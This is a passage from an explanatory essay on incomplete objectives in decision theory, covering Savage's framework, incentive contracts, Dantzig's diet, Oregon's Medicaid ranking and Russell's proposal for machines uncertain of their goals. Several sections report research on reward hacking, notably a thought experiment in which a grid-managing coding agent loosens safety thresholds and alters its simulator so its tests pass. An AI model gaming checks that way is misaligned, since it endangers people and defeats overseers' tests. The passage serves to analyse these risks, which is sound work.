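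Wasserstrom considered a man who has promised to look after someone's gun and return it on request. The owner, who has been talking about suicide, arrives in despair and asks for it. The rule "Always keep your promises" seems to have good consequences, but here it would require the man to hand over the gun. Wasserstrom answered that a better rule would make an exception when keeping a promise would very probably lead to someone's immediate death.

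That verdict is surely right, but it creates a difficulty for the proposal. If one bad result justifies an exception, so might the next, until the rule amounts to "do whatever has the best consequences" and no longer makes decisions predictable. Someone who accepts the two levels can reply that an exception must also be justified as a rule, which many people will apply, some of them carelessly. An exception for imminent death might pass that test where "unless breaking the promise would be better" would fail. Legal realists, who stressed the judge's own part in deciding cases, would add that much of the decision comes before the deduction, when the judge settles what happened, whether a caravan counts as a home, and which of several rules applies. Her views about consequences can affect each of these choices without appearing in the reasons she gives.

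### Savage's acts, states and outcomes

Expected-utility theory takes consequences into account. Its best-known version defines an act entirely by the consequences it would have in different circumstances.

The statistician Leonard Savage set this version out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with states and outcomes. States are ways the world might be that the person deciding cannot control and is unsure about. Outcomes, which he also called consequences, are the good or bad things that may happen to her. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a stroll without an umbrella is the act that assigns "very comfortable stroll" to the state in which it stays dry and "miserable wet stroll" to the state in which it rains. A stroll with an umbrella assigns "comfortable stroll" to both. The formula for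 expected utility is the same as before, except that it uses the probabilities of states:

*U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Here *f*(*s*) is the outcome that the act *f* would have in state *s*. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy his axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility. Under one of these axioms, the sure-thing principle, she must ignore any state in which the acts she is comparing have the same outcome. For instance, if a severe enough drought would leave the town equally short of water whichever site it chose, the possibility of such a drought gives the council no reason to prefer either site.

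The theory also requires full descriptions of the outcomes. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, "I drink lemonade this weekend" is incomplete because lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome has to include the weather. In the handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, Johanna Thoma quotes Savage's description of an outcome as "everything that might happen to the person" and reports a test proposed by the philosopher James Joyce. Under this test, a description is incomplete if the person would prefer the outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. "The town has enough water" is therefore incomplete for any councillor who cares whether the villagers still have their homes.

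### Leaving out the dam failure

Suppose a dam at A would stand on doubtful ground. If it holds, the council saves 30 million compared with building at B. If it fails, the flood costs 5,000 million in all. Engineers put the chance of failure at 0.01. The ground at B is sound, and the council counts building there as 0. In millions, its table is:

| | A dam at A would hold (probability 0.99) | A dam at A would fail (probability 0.01) | Expected value |
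|---|---|---|---|
| Build at A | +30 | −5,000 | −20.3 |
| Build at B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of building at A is 0.99 × 30 − 0.01 × 5,000 = 29.7 − 50 = −20.3, so the council should build at B. If nobody lists the failure, the council in effect gives the saving of 30 million a probability of 1. The expected value of A is then +30, and A appears much better than B. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so checking it again would not reveal the omission.

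The headings refer to what a dam at A *would* do because Savage's method needs states whose probabilities do not depend on which act the person chooses. Whether a dam at A would fail if built is a fact about the ground, whatever the council decides. "A dam bursts" would not meet this condition, since a dam can burst at A only if the council builds one there.

A small difference in the chance of failure can change the decision here. The two sites are equally good when that chance is 30/5,030, or about 0.6 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, building at A is worth +4.85 million and the council should choose it. Engineers may be unable to tell 0.5 per cent from 1 per cent, but that is a problem with the evidence, and a council that refused to calculate would still face it.

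This council would hate to lose 5,000 million, but its list of outcomes doesn't include the failure. Adding a column to the table corrects the mistake, provided that somebody thinks of the failure. It is a different problem when planners foresee an effect but leave it out of their objective.

### Small worlds and unknown possibilities

People sometimes leave out outcomes on purpose. Following Savage's instructions exactly would mean listing everything that might matter to a choice, which he knew nobody could do. He thought it absurd to plan one's whole life as a single decision. People make real decisions in what he called small worlds, simplified versions of the "grand world" that contains every relevant detail.

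Thoma illustrates this with a decision about whether to live on a boat for a year. The boat has a 50 per cent chance of being seaworthy. Living on it has a utility of 200 if it is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home has a utility of 100, which makes the boat the better option. But the calculation omits money, and a year on a seaworthy boat with nothing to live on would have a utility well below 200. Joyce holds that a person may rely on a small world to the extent that she has good reason to believe she would reach the same decision using the grand world.

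His condition works well for details that someone has considered and dismissed. The council can ignore the colour of the pumping station, because no colour could outweigh 30 million. Leaving out the dam failure breaks the condition, because it turns −20.3 into +30. But the council can't discover this without thinking about dam failures, which it has not done.

Very full descriptions have drawbacks too. They take time, and Thoma notes that they can stop the theory from constraining choices. Suppose somebody prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c*. The axioms forbid such circular preferences. But she could say that "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" are two different outcomes, and the circle disappears. If people may always do this, no pattern of choices counts as inconsistent. Some philosophers therefore add a rule about which differences it is reasonable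 to care about, which restricts the content of preferences as well as their consistency.

In other cases, people leave out an outcome because they haven't thought of it. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, distinguishes this condition, which economists call unawareness, from more familiar kinds of ignorance. A roulette player knows the possible results and their probabilities, such as 1/37 for each number on a European wheel. Someone betting on a football match may know everything that could affect the result without knowing how likely any of it is. People considering solar geo-engineering to cool the planet are probably in a worse position, since there may be important outcomes they cannot yet describe.

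In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. People can be unaware of a possibility because they lack the concept, as early industrialists did with global warming, or because they are absent-minded, like someone who compares careers by pay and hours and forgets about health. Steele and Stefánsson group these cases together because they have the same effect on the decision.

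One of their examples is based on Australia's attempt in the 1920s to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist considers releasing a moth that may eat it. She lists two states, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it doesn't. It doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. She also overlooks other options, such as a targeted chemical. In the real case the moth destroyed the cactus, but some other species that Australians introduced to control pests were less successful.

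A consequence that nobody listed can also favour the option people chose. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a workable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson argue that hydropower was probably the right choice, although the people who chose it didn't know that it would affect the climate less, which was one of the best reasons to choose it. A good result is therefore poor evidence that the people who decided had thought of everything.

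A formal method can take account of possibilities that nobody has thought of only if the person deciding suspects that she is missing something. People often do suspect this, and they learn from experience which sorts of project bring surprises. They can then add a catch-all entry to the table, "something we have not thought of", and estimate its probability and cost from the past. Suppose two in every hundred reservoirs have caused serious trouble that nobody foresaw, at an average cost of 1,000 million. If the council has overlooked the danger of dam failure but adds this entry, the figure for site A falls from +30 to 0.98 × 30 − 0.02 × 1,000 = +9.4. But if the same entry applies to site B, its figure falls from 0 to −20, and A is still 29.4 million ahead. A general allowance for surprises makes little difference to the comparison unless the council has reason to think one site more prone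 to them.

Leaving out the catch-all is hard to defend, because it means being certain that the list is complete, and someone certain of that should be willing to bet her life on it. Theorists disagree about how to reason with such an entry and what to do when it turns into something definite. Under a rule called reverse Bayesianism, learning of a new possibility should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Suppose the council thinks small repairs are twice as likely as large ones, and a geologist then mentions old mine workings under site A that nobody had considered. The rule would keep the ratio at two to one, although the news seems to make large repairs more likely. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, offer a model without this requirement. It includes "shadow propositions", placeholders for what a person only vaguely suspects, which she can replace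 when she learns of something new. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox probability theory needs no amendment, because a person who becomes aware of something is dividing up a possibility that she already recognised in a cruder form.

The council would not have learned about the mine from any of these proposals. They concern how to reason when someone suspects a gap or has already filled it, but filling it takes a geologist, or a villager whose grandfather worked underground. The precautionary principle calls for extra care where disaster is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers interpret it as guidance for this stage, when people are still setting up the problem. They should look hard for further options and describe the possible outcomes in detail before they apply any rule of choice. A council that did so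 might find both the mine and the leaking pipes that it could mend instead of building a dam.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Deciding by consequences can also go wrong when everybody has listed them correctly. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and the mathematician Albert Tucker turned into a story about two suspects, here called Ruth and Carl. The police question them separately and make each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves six years. If both stay silent, the police can prove only a minor offence, and each serves one year.

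| | Carl stays silent | Carl confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth stays silent** | Ruth 1 year, Carl 1 year | Ruth 10 years, Carl 0 |
| **Ruth confesses** | Ruth 0, Carl 10 years | Ruth 6 years, Carl 6 years |

Suppose Ruth and Carl each want only to spend as little time in prison as possible. If Carl stays silent, Ruth serves no time by confessing and one year by staying silent. If he confesses, she serves six years by confessing and ten by staying silent. She does better by confessing either way, so she doesn't need to guess what he will do. Calculating expected utility leads to the same choice. If *q* is the probability that Carl confesses, she can expect 6*q* years if she confesses and (1 − *q*) + 10*q* = 1 + 9*q* if she does not. Confessing shortens her expected sentence by 1 + 3*q* years, which is more than zero whatever *q* is. Carl can reason the same way, so both confess and serve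 six years, although both would have preferred to serve one year each.

The council's table left out the failure, but this table leaves out nothing. Ruth foresees every outcome and correctly predicts what her own confession will do. But she chooses only her own act, and it does not affect Carl's. They would both be better off if neither confessed, but neither of them can bring that about alone. Under Kant's test, Ruth would have to consider what would happen if everyone acted on the same policy, which her calculation leaves out.

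The puzzle concerns people who have their own aims, whatever those are, and who rank the outcomes in this order. Someone who says that Ruth ought to care about Carl may be describing a different situation. If each of them wanted to keep their combined time in prison as short as possible, both would stay silent, since Ruth's silence would reduce the total from ten years to two if Carl stayed silent, and from twelve to ten if he confessed. But then the numbers in the table would no longer represent everything that matters to them, and they would not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

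The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even self-interested people have reason to become the kind of person who cooperates with others of the same kind, since such people will trust one another and serve one year instead of six. Most game theorists reply that being known as trustworthy may well be in Ruth's interest, but once Carl has made up his mind, confessing still shortens her sentence. Repeated meetings can change this, because a person who confesses today may suffer for it later.

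People can also change the consequences. Suppose two towns draw on the same underground water, and each gains by pumping more, whatever the other does. If both pump freely, the water runs low and both end up worse off than if they had held back. They could agree to install meters and fine a town that takes more than its share. If the fine is larger than the gain from extra pumping, each town will do best by holding back, even if it still thinks only of itself. But the towns can only make such an agreement if they consider it as an option, rather than just considering how much to pump.

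## What happens to the things an objective leaves out?

Planners can foresee that a plan will harm something, dislike that effect, and still leave it out of the objective they maximise, perhaps because they have no good way to measure it or expect someone else to look after it. If the thing harmed needs the same water, money or time as the things they are maximising, they will not just neglect it but take those resources away from it, because doing so improves the score and the loss isn't counted in the calculation.

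### Water for the town and water for the river

Suppose a water authority divides 100 units of water each year between a town (*x*) and a river (*y*). Each extra unit given to either one adds less value than the one before. The town needs water to drink before it needs water to wash cars, and a little water helps the fish more in a dry river bed than in a full one. To reflect this, let the true value of a division be √*x* + √*y*.

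| Supply (*x*) | River (*y*) | True value (√*x* + √*y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The best division gives 50 units to each. An authority that maximises *x* alone gives the town everything, and the true value is 10. This can happen even if nobody at the authority wants to harm the fish. The authority takes even the last unit from the river, which adds only 0.05 to √*x* and removes 1 from √*y*, because its objective does not include √*y*.

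Maximising the town's supply does harm only later on. If the authority starts with 10 units for the town and 90 for the river, each unit it moves to the town increases both the supply and the true value until the town has 50. After that, the supply keeps rising but the true value falls, and once the town has more than 90 units, the result is worse than at the start. An official who reviewed the policy in its early years could honestly report that maximising supply had worked.

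A constraint would recover most of the loss. If the authority must leave at least 20 units in the river, maximising supply gives a true value of 13.4. The authority doesn't need to know exactly how much the river is worth, since any minimum between 20 and 80 would do at least as well, but someone has to notice that the objective leaves the river out.

The loss can also be much worse. Suppose the true value is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. An equal division then scores 7.8, and a division of 99 to 1 scores 4.6. If the river gets only 0.01 units, the score is about 0, and it falls without limit as the river's share approaches zero, so no amount of extra supply could make up for a dry river. The authority would maximise *x* under either formula, so it could not tell from its own figures whether the loss was small or total.

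### Paying for measurable work

The same problem arises at work, where one person (the principal) sets the target and another (the agent) decides how to spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account. One of its examples is the American dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect things the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in speaking and writing.

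In the model, a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the school can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. She does some of both even without a bonus. What matters is how much effort on thinking each extra hour on basic skills displaces, which we can call *d*. If an extra hour is worth *B*₁ when she spends it on basic skills and *B*₂ when she spends it on thinking, and she doesn't mind financial risk, the best rate for the bonus is:

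bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

Suppose both kinds of effort are worth 1. If an hour on basic skills displaces nothing, the best bonus is 1. If it displaces half an hour on thinking, the best bonus falls to 0.5. But teaching basic skills might make it easier to teach thinking. If each hour on basic skills leads the teacher to spend an extra half-hour on thinking, *d* is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to 1.5. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, economists call two tasks substitutes when effort on one makes effort on the other harder, and complements when it makes the other easier. So the critics of test-based pay are right only if the tasks are substitutes, and nobody can tell whether they are by looking at the tests.

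Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. They assume that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured work, that the builder finds all his tasks equally tiring, and that he will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality would then lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus. On a fixed wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, and will do as the owner asks.

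They think this helps explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include incentives to finish on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do, since buyers of commercial buildings can specify and monitor quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify such a clause. The result assumes a builder who takes no pride in his work. A real builder might well neglect the details somewhat to earn a bonus without abandoning them.

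Some people raise their scores without even doing the work being measured. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to a state test so that her own performance rating would improve.

Better measurement is one remedy, but Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest others. An employer can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, or can restrict what employees do instead of paying them for results. The water authority might make a separate agency responsible only for the river, though somebody would still have to divide the water between the two bodies.

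### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. She prefers more of every attribute, but limited resources prevent her from having as much as she likes of everything. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot increases its objective as far as it can.

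They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute will be at its floor. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor, the robot could take a little from it and use that to increase a mentioned attribute. This would improve the robot's score, so the state would not be final. In the river example, the final state is the division of 100 to 0.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result need not be bad. If the true value were 2*x* + *y*, each unit would always be worth more to the town than to the river, and giving the town everything would be correct.

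Their main theorem therefore needs two stronger conditions. The first is that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or undesirable. This typically holds when putting more resources into a single attribute has diminishing returns. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to make things very bad before it reaches its minimum. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off than any level she names, whichever attributes she mentioned and however the robot works. The square-root version of the river example fails the second condition because a dry river still has a true value of 10. The logarithmic version behaves as the theorem describes.

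Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also modelled a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value rose at first and later fell, whichever two of the four they put in the objective.

The theorem assumes that nobody revises the objective. One remedy is to make the robot keep every attribute the objective leaves out at its present level, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things, and the original problem was that those things are hard to list.

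The other remedy is to revise the objective often. The person names in the objective whatever would benefit most from a little more of the resources, lets the robot work for a while, and then reassesses. When the town has 10 units of water and the river has 90, an extra unit is worth about three times as much to the town, so the water authority can safely maximise supply for now. If it checks after every few units, it will find that an extra unit is worth almost the same to both when the town has about 50, and stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not stop them from changing its objective.

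### When is it safe to leave something out?

Leaving something out of an objective does little harm if it does not compete with what the objective includes. If the authority protects an upstream forest because the trees keep the town's water clean, the fish also benefit, whether or not the objective includes them. Holmstrom and Milgrom model this as a case of complementary tasks.

Leaving something out also does little harm if it has little value. Suppose the true value were √*x* + 0.1√*y*. The best possible division would then score 10.05, and maximising supply alone would score 10. The authority's staff might have more useful work to do than spending a year measuring the fish for a gain of half a per cent.

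People can also stop before they reach the maximum. If the town needs 60 units and the authority has no reason to pump more, the other 40 stay in the river, and the true value is 14.07, close to the best available. Herbert Simon called accepting a good enough option "satisficing". It protects the river here only because the water the town doesn't need stays there by default. If the authority could sell the other 40 units to a neighbouring town, nothing in its objective would count against the sale.

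*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models. If a model can earn full marks for a correct answer whether or not it follows the user's other instructions, it may simply take the easier path. It can therefore neglect the instructions even when following them would not lower its score, because the objective gives it no reason to follow them.

### How much harm should one expect?

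Wang and Huang (2026) make a stronger claim in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis to AI systems. Reward hacking means exploiting gaps in an objective to score well without doing what its designer wanted. Wang and Huang argue that it is a structural consequence of optimising an incomplete measure rather than a bug that engineers could fix.

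Their agent responds partly to its score and partly to the designer's real aim. A number λ between 0 and 1 represents how far the score drives it. In a simple version of the river example, where the score rewards only supply, such an agent would maximise √*x* + (1 − λ)√*y*. If λ is 0.8, it leaves the river about 4 units, and the true value is 11.8. If λ is 0.5, it leaves 20 units, as the constraint did, and the true value is 13.4.

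Wang and Huang prove that some distortion remains whenever λ is above zero, but it may not be serious. If λ is 0.1, the river still gets about 45 units, and the loss in true value is only 0.02. Wang and Huang assume that the quality of each part of a task depends only on the effort the agent puts into that part, and that all the parts draw on one budget of effort. These assumptions exclude the complementary tasks that made a large bonus desirable in the original model.

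They also argue that the problem gets worse as AI systems acquire more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. If every pair matters, a system with 10 tools has at least 55 things to check, and a system with 20 tools has at least 210. To keep up, developers would have to increase their spending on evaluation about as fast as the number of pairs grows. The harm from falling behind depends on how many of the unchecked interactions matter.

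*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins by conceding that most of the reward hacking researchers have described is benign, and that designers can usually fix the objective afterwards. The paper is concerned with extremely capable systems that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes.

In one thought experiment, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. To reduce outages, the agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less capable agent would probably never get such a change accepted, so in this model the danger comes from the agent's competence.

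They then ask how much information about people's values an objective must contain to be safe. Their theorem gives a minimum, in bits:

information ≥ *D* / *p*

Here *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the single most achievable outcome. *D* depends on how far the safety standard exceeds the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective. When *p* is small, any one good outcome the designer describes will probably turn out to be impossible, so she has to describe many alternatives.

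Marklund and colleagues suggest that the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes, supposing that it could take terabytes just to specify one outcome. But pointing to a safe outcome takes that much information only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. If one in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough. The formula can give much smaller totals. Suppose the safety standard is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the highest possible value, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and if *p* is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte.

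The true requirement could be far above the minimum, so this does not show that the danger is small. The danger depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are, which the theorem cannot determine. The main version also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In a second version, the agent can generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People usually generalise better than the agent in either version, since someone who learns that flooding one village is bad can guess that flooding the next one is bad too.

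Marklund and colleagues also prove that a system with suitably limited capabilities can do better than doing nothing, even when its objective contains little information. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The water authority was in a similar position when it had moved only some of the water.

Other researchers have studied objectives that are inaccurate rather than incomplete. The usual warning is Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose an employer hires whoever scores highest on a test. The top scorers will still be good if large errors in the scores are rare, but if very large errors are common enough, many of the top scores will be badly wrong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a "weak" form of the law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, from a "strong" form, in which it does harm.

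Earlier analyses had assumed that a measure's errors were independent of the goal, meaning the quality people wanted. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped this assumption. They found that if extreme values of both the goal and the error are rare, dependence between the two does not change the kind of effect optimisation has. They also give an example in which extreme errors are more common and over-optimisation occurs. Some measures therefore remain useful as targets, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is too simple.

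An objective can also contain too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate step can make it optimal to stay there and never pursue the real goal. For example, a water authority that earned credit for commissioning surveys might keep commissioning them and never repair a pipe. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), even a mediocre score for a bad output can slow a system's training by keeping it near that output, although other errors may help, as the title suggests.

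### The cheapest adequate diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the least a person could spend on an adequate diet. He considered nine nutritional requirements, such as calories, protein and vitamin C, and found a diet that met them for $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. The year's food consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and 285 pounds of dried navy beans.

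Stigler had no method for finding the exact minimum. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that in 1947 Stigler's problem became the first large test of a method Dantzig had developed for solving linear programs. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to solve it for 77 foods. The answer was $39.69, only 24 cents below Stigler's estimate.

Stigler's calculation succeeded as arithmetic, but few people would want to eat the diet it produced. In the BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht remarks, "You wouldn't call that a diet." The calculation leaves out taste and variety, as NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem* warns. This did no harm, because Stigler was estimating the minimum cost of nutrition and did not recommend that anyone live on the result. He was less fair when he complained that officials had recommended low-cost diets at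 twice the price, since some of the extra money presumably paid for meals that people would finish.

Dantzig did try to live on the result of a similar calculation. In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his meals. He limited himself to fewer than 1,500 calories a day and entered data on more than 500 foods. He was always hungry on diets, so he wanted to maximise the feeling of being full. He used the weight of the food minus the weight of its water as a proxy for that feeling.

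The first menu looked plausible except for 500 gallons of vinegar. His data listed vinegar as containing no water, so by his measure it was extremely filling. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and ran the program again, and the new menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor answered that most people had enough sense not to eat too much.

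Dantzig set a limit of three cubes. The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. He limited the bran, and two pounds of blackstrap molasses, which has similar nutrients, took its place. His wife Anne then lost patience. She put him on a diet of her own, using some ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig tells this as a comic story and may have embellished it over the years, but the doctor's answer explains why the requirements had no limit on salt. The people who wrote them expected a person with ordinary sense to use them. That was reasonable until Dantzig gave them to a program that had no such sense. He could correct each mistake once he saw it, but that didn't help him predict which food would cause the next one.

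### Oregon's list of treatments

Oregon tried something similar with medicine. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, covered only Oregonians with incomes below 58 per cent of the federal poverty level. The state wanted to cover everyone below the poverty level, and planned to fund this by paying only for a basic set of services. *Priority setting in health care* describes how the state's Health Services Commission held 11 public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey. It used the answers to develop a scale of well-being, then ranked condition-treatment pairs by cost-effectiveness.

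The ranking, which appeared in 1990, placed tooth capping just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill a woman without treatment. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a cap costs $40 and improves a patient's quality of life by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four years. It provides 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 years of full health, at $100 a year. Suppose an operation costs $4,000 and improves quality of life by 0.8 for 50 years. It provides 40 years of full health, also at $100 a year. The treatments tie because the state could cap 100 teeth for the price of one operation, and those caps would together provide the same 40 years.

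After a public outcry, the commission abandoned the method. The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that it conflicted with the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. If this duty is genuine, the formula left out something important. A defender could reply that the people who lose when a state spends its money on rescues are just as real, although nobody knows their names. Poor cost data also affected the ranking, so the outcry alone doesn't show whether the formula was wrong or only the data used in it.

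The commission then sorted treatments into 17 broad categories, ranked the categories by judgment and moved individual treatments by hand. The federal government rejected this version in 1992, partly because it feared that the survey had undervalued the lives of disabled people. It approved another revision in 1993. In the end, Oregon did not ration care on a large scale. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* reports that the list produced no savings and that no other state copied it.

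The commission consulted the public at 58 meetings before it published anything, but people still objected to the result. At the meetings, they had talked about what they valued in health care without seeing how a formula would turn their answers into a ranking. Many could recognise a bad ranking but had not been able to state a rule that would have prevented it.

### A machine that is unsure of the objective

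Dantzig and the people of Oregon could see that something had gone wrong, but the signs of a bad objective are often less obvious. In *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, a response to Recht's book, the machine-learning researcher Cho admits that people often fool themselves by declaring an incorrect proxy to be the perfect objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants to build machines that do not assume their objective is perfect.

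In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2019) observes that his field has defined intelligence in machines as the ability to achieve their objectives. One of his examples is a program that chooses what people see on social media and maximises the chance that they click on it. It could do this by learning what they like, but it could also change what they like, because it can get more clicks from people who are more predictable. Russell thinks people with extreme views are more predictable, and he blames such programs for serious political damage. The incentive he describes is real, but working out how much of the damage it caused would take separate evidence.

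In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) explain Russell's proposal that a machine should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. The machine would then have a reason to ask before acting and to let people switch it off.

Suppose the water authority's planning program is deciding whether to take more water from the river. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to people gaining 10 units of value and 0.4 to their losing 20. Taking the water without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the program asks first and takes the water only if people approve, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, assuming people know what is good for them and asking does not itself reduce the value.

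Even if the chance of a gain is 0.9, asking is worth 9 and going ahead is worth 7. The advantage of asking disappears as the program becomes certain. If asking reduces the value by 1 unit, a program that is more than 95 per cent sure of a gain will do better, by its own estimate, to go ahead. The proposal therefore depends on the program having the right amount of doubt about the right things. If it gives no probability to anyone caring about the river, it will not ask about the river, just as the council could not allow for a dam failure it had not thought of.

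Despite these limits, Russell's proposal addresses much of what went wrong in the earlier cases. A program that treated Dantzig's proxy as incomplete evidence of what he wanted might have checked with him before it ordered the vinegar. Marklund and colleagues also list learning people's preferences during use as a possible way to reduce risk without limiting what a system can do. The proposal also resembles the remedy of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which people keep revising the objective as they see its results.

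Wright and Sparks call Russell's proposal a helpful step but think he should have gone further. His machine is designed to learn what people want, but not whether they ought to want it. Russell recognises that what people want is not always good. Wright and Sparks think a machine that helps people achieve pointless ends very efficiently is not really intelligent. They want machines that respond to reasons for adopting one end rather than another, and believe this would also explain why, and in what way, a machine should be uncertain about people's ends. They do not claim that machines could have the kind of freedom that Kant thought morality requires.

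Their objection fairly describes Russell's machine. If the council leader who hates the 40 families owned one, and it considered only her wishes, it would learn that she wanted to flood their homes and would help her do it. Russell can reply that the machine should consider the families' wishes too, but it would then need a way to weigh their wishes against hers, and asking her more questions would not provide one.

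Wright and Sparks offer a direction for research, not a design, and it has its own danger. A machine that could judge ends might refuse to help the leader, but it might also decide that the town was wrong to care about the river. Since it would no longer be trying to find out what people wanted, their objections would give it less reason to stop.

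## Is having people's consent the same as giving them what they want?

A planning program that asks people before taking water from their river may ask only to find out what they want. In that case, it would have no reason to ask if it could predict their answers perfectly. But people often ask permission even when they can guess the answer, because they think they aren't entitled to act without it. Some acts wrong a person unless she consents to them, even if whoever does them has guessed her wishes correctly.

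### How consent works

A surgeon who cuts into a patient without her consent is normally assaulting her, even if the same cut, made with the same skill, would have been treatment had she consented. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that this was assault and battery, although he had meant well.

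Philosophers call consent a normative power, meaning that a person can use it to change what others are allowed to do. If a householder tells the council's surveyors that they may cross her garden, they are no longer trespassing when they do so. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, a study of consent to the use of personal data, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) add that consent can create a commitment. If the householder signs a contract to sell the council her house, she permits the council to take it and promises to hand it over.

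Medicine was slow to recognise this power. Pistilli and Trevelin recall that Hippocratic tradition advised doctors to "conceal most things from the patient". Attitudes changed in the twentieth century, particularly after the Nuremberg Code, a response to the medical atrocities of the Second World War. Since the 1970s, writers on medical ethics have usually held that consent is valid only if the person is competent to decide, has adequate information and chooses voluntarily.

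Suppose three of the 40 households sign a form allowing the council to flood their homes. One signatory has advanced dementia and does not understand what she is signing. Another signs after reading a false claim in a leaflet that the water will stop short of his house. The third signs because an official has threatened to close the village school if she refuses. None of the three has given valid consent.

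These conditions come in degrees. No surgeon can describe everything that might go wrong, and a patient who will die without an operation has little choice about having it. Her consent is still usually valid. Somebody has to decide how much understanding and freedom are enough, and the standard may reasonably be stricter for a risky operation than for a blood test.

People can also usually withdraw permission. The householder can tell the surveyors to leave her garden, and a volunteer can leave a medical trial without giving a reason. But the seller of a house normally can't back out after signing the contract, because the buyer has relied on her commitment. If the council's form records only that it "has the occupier's consent", a reader can't tell whether she can still withdraw it.

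### Refusing a benefit and agreeing to a loss

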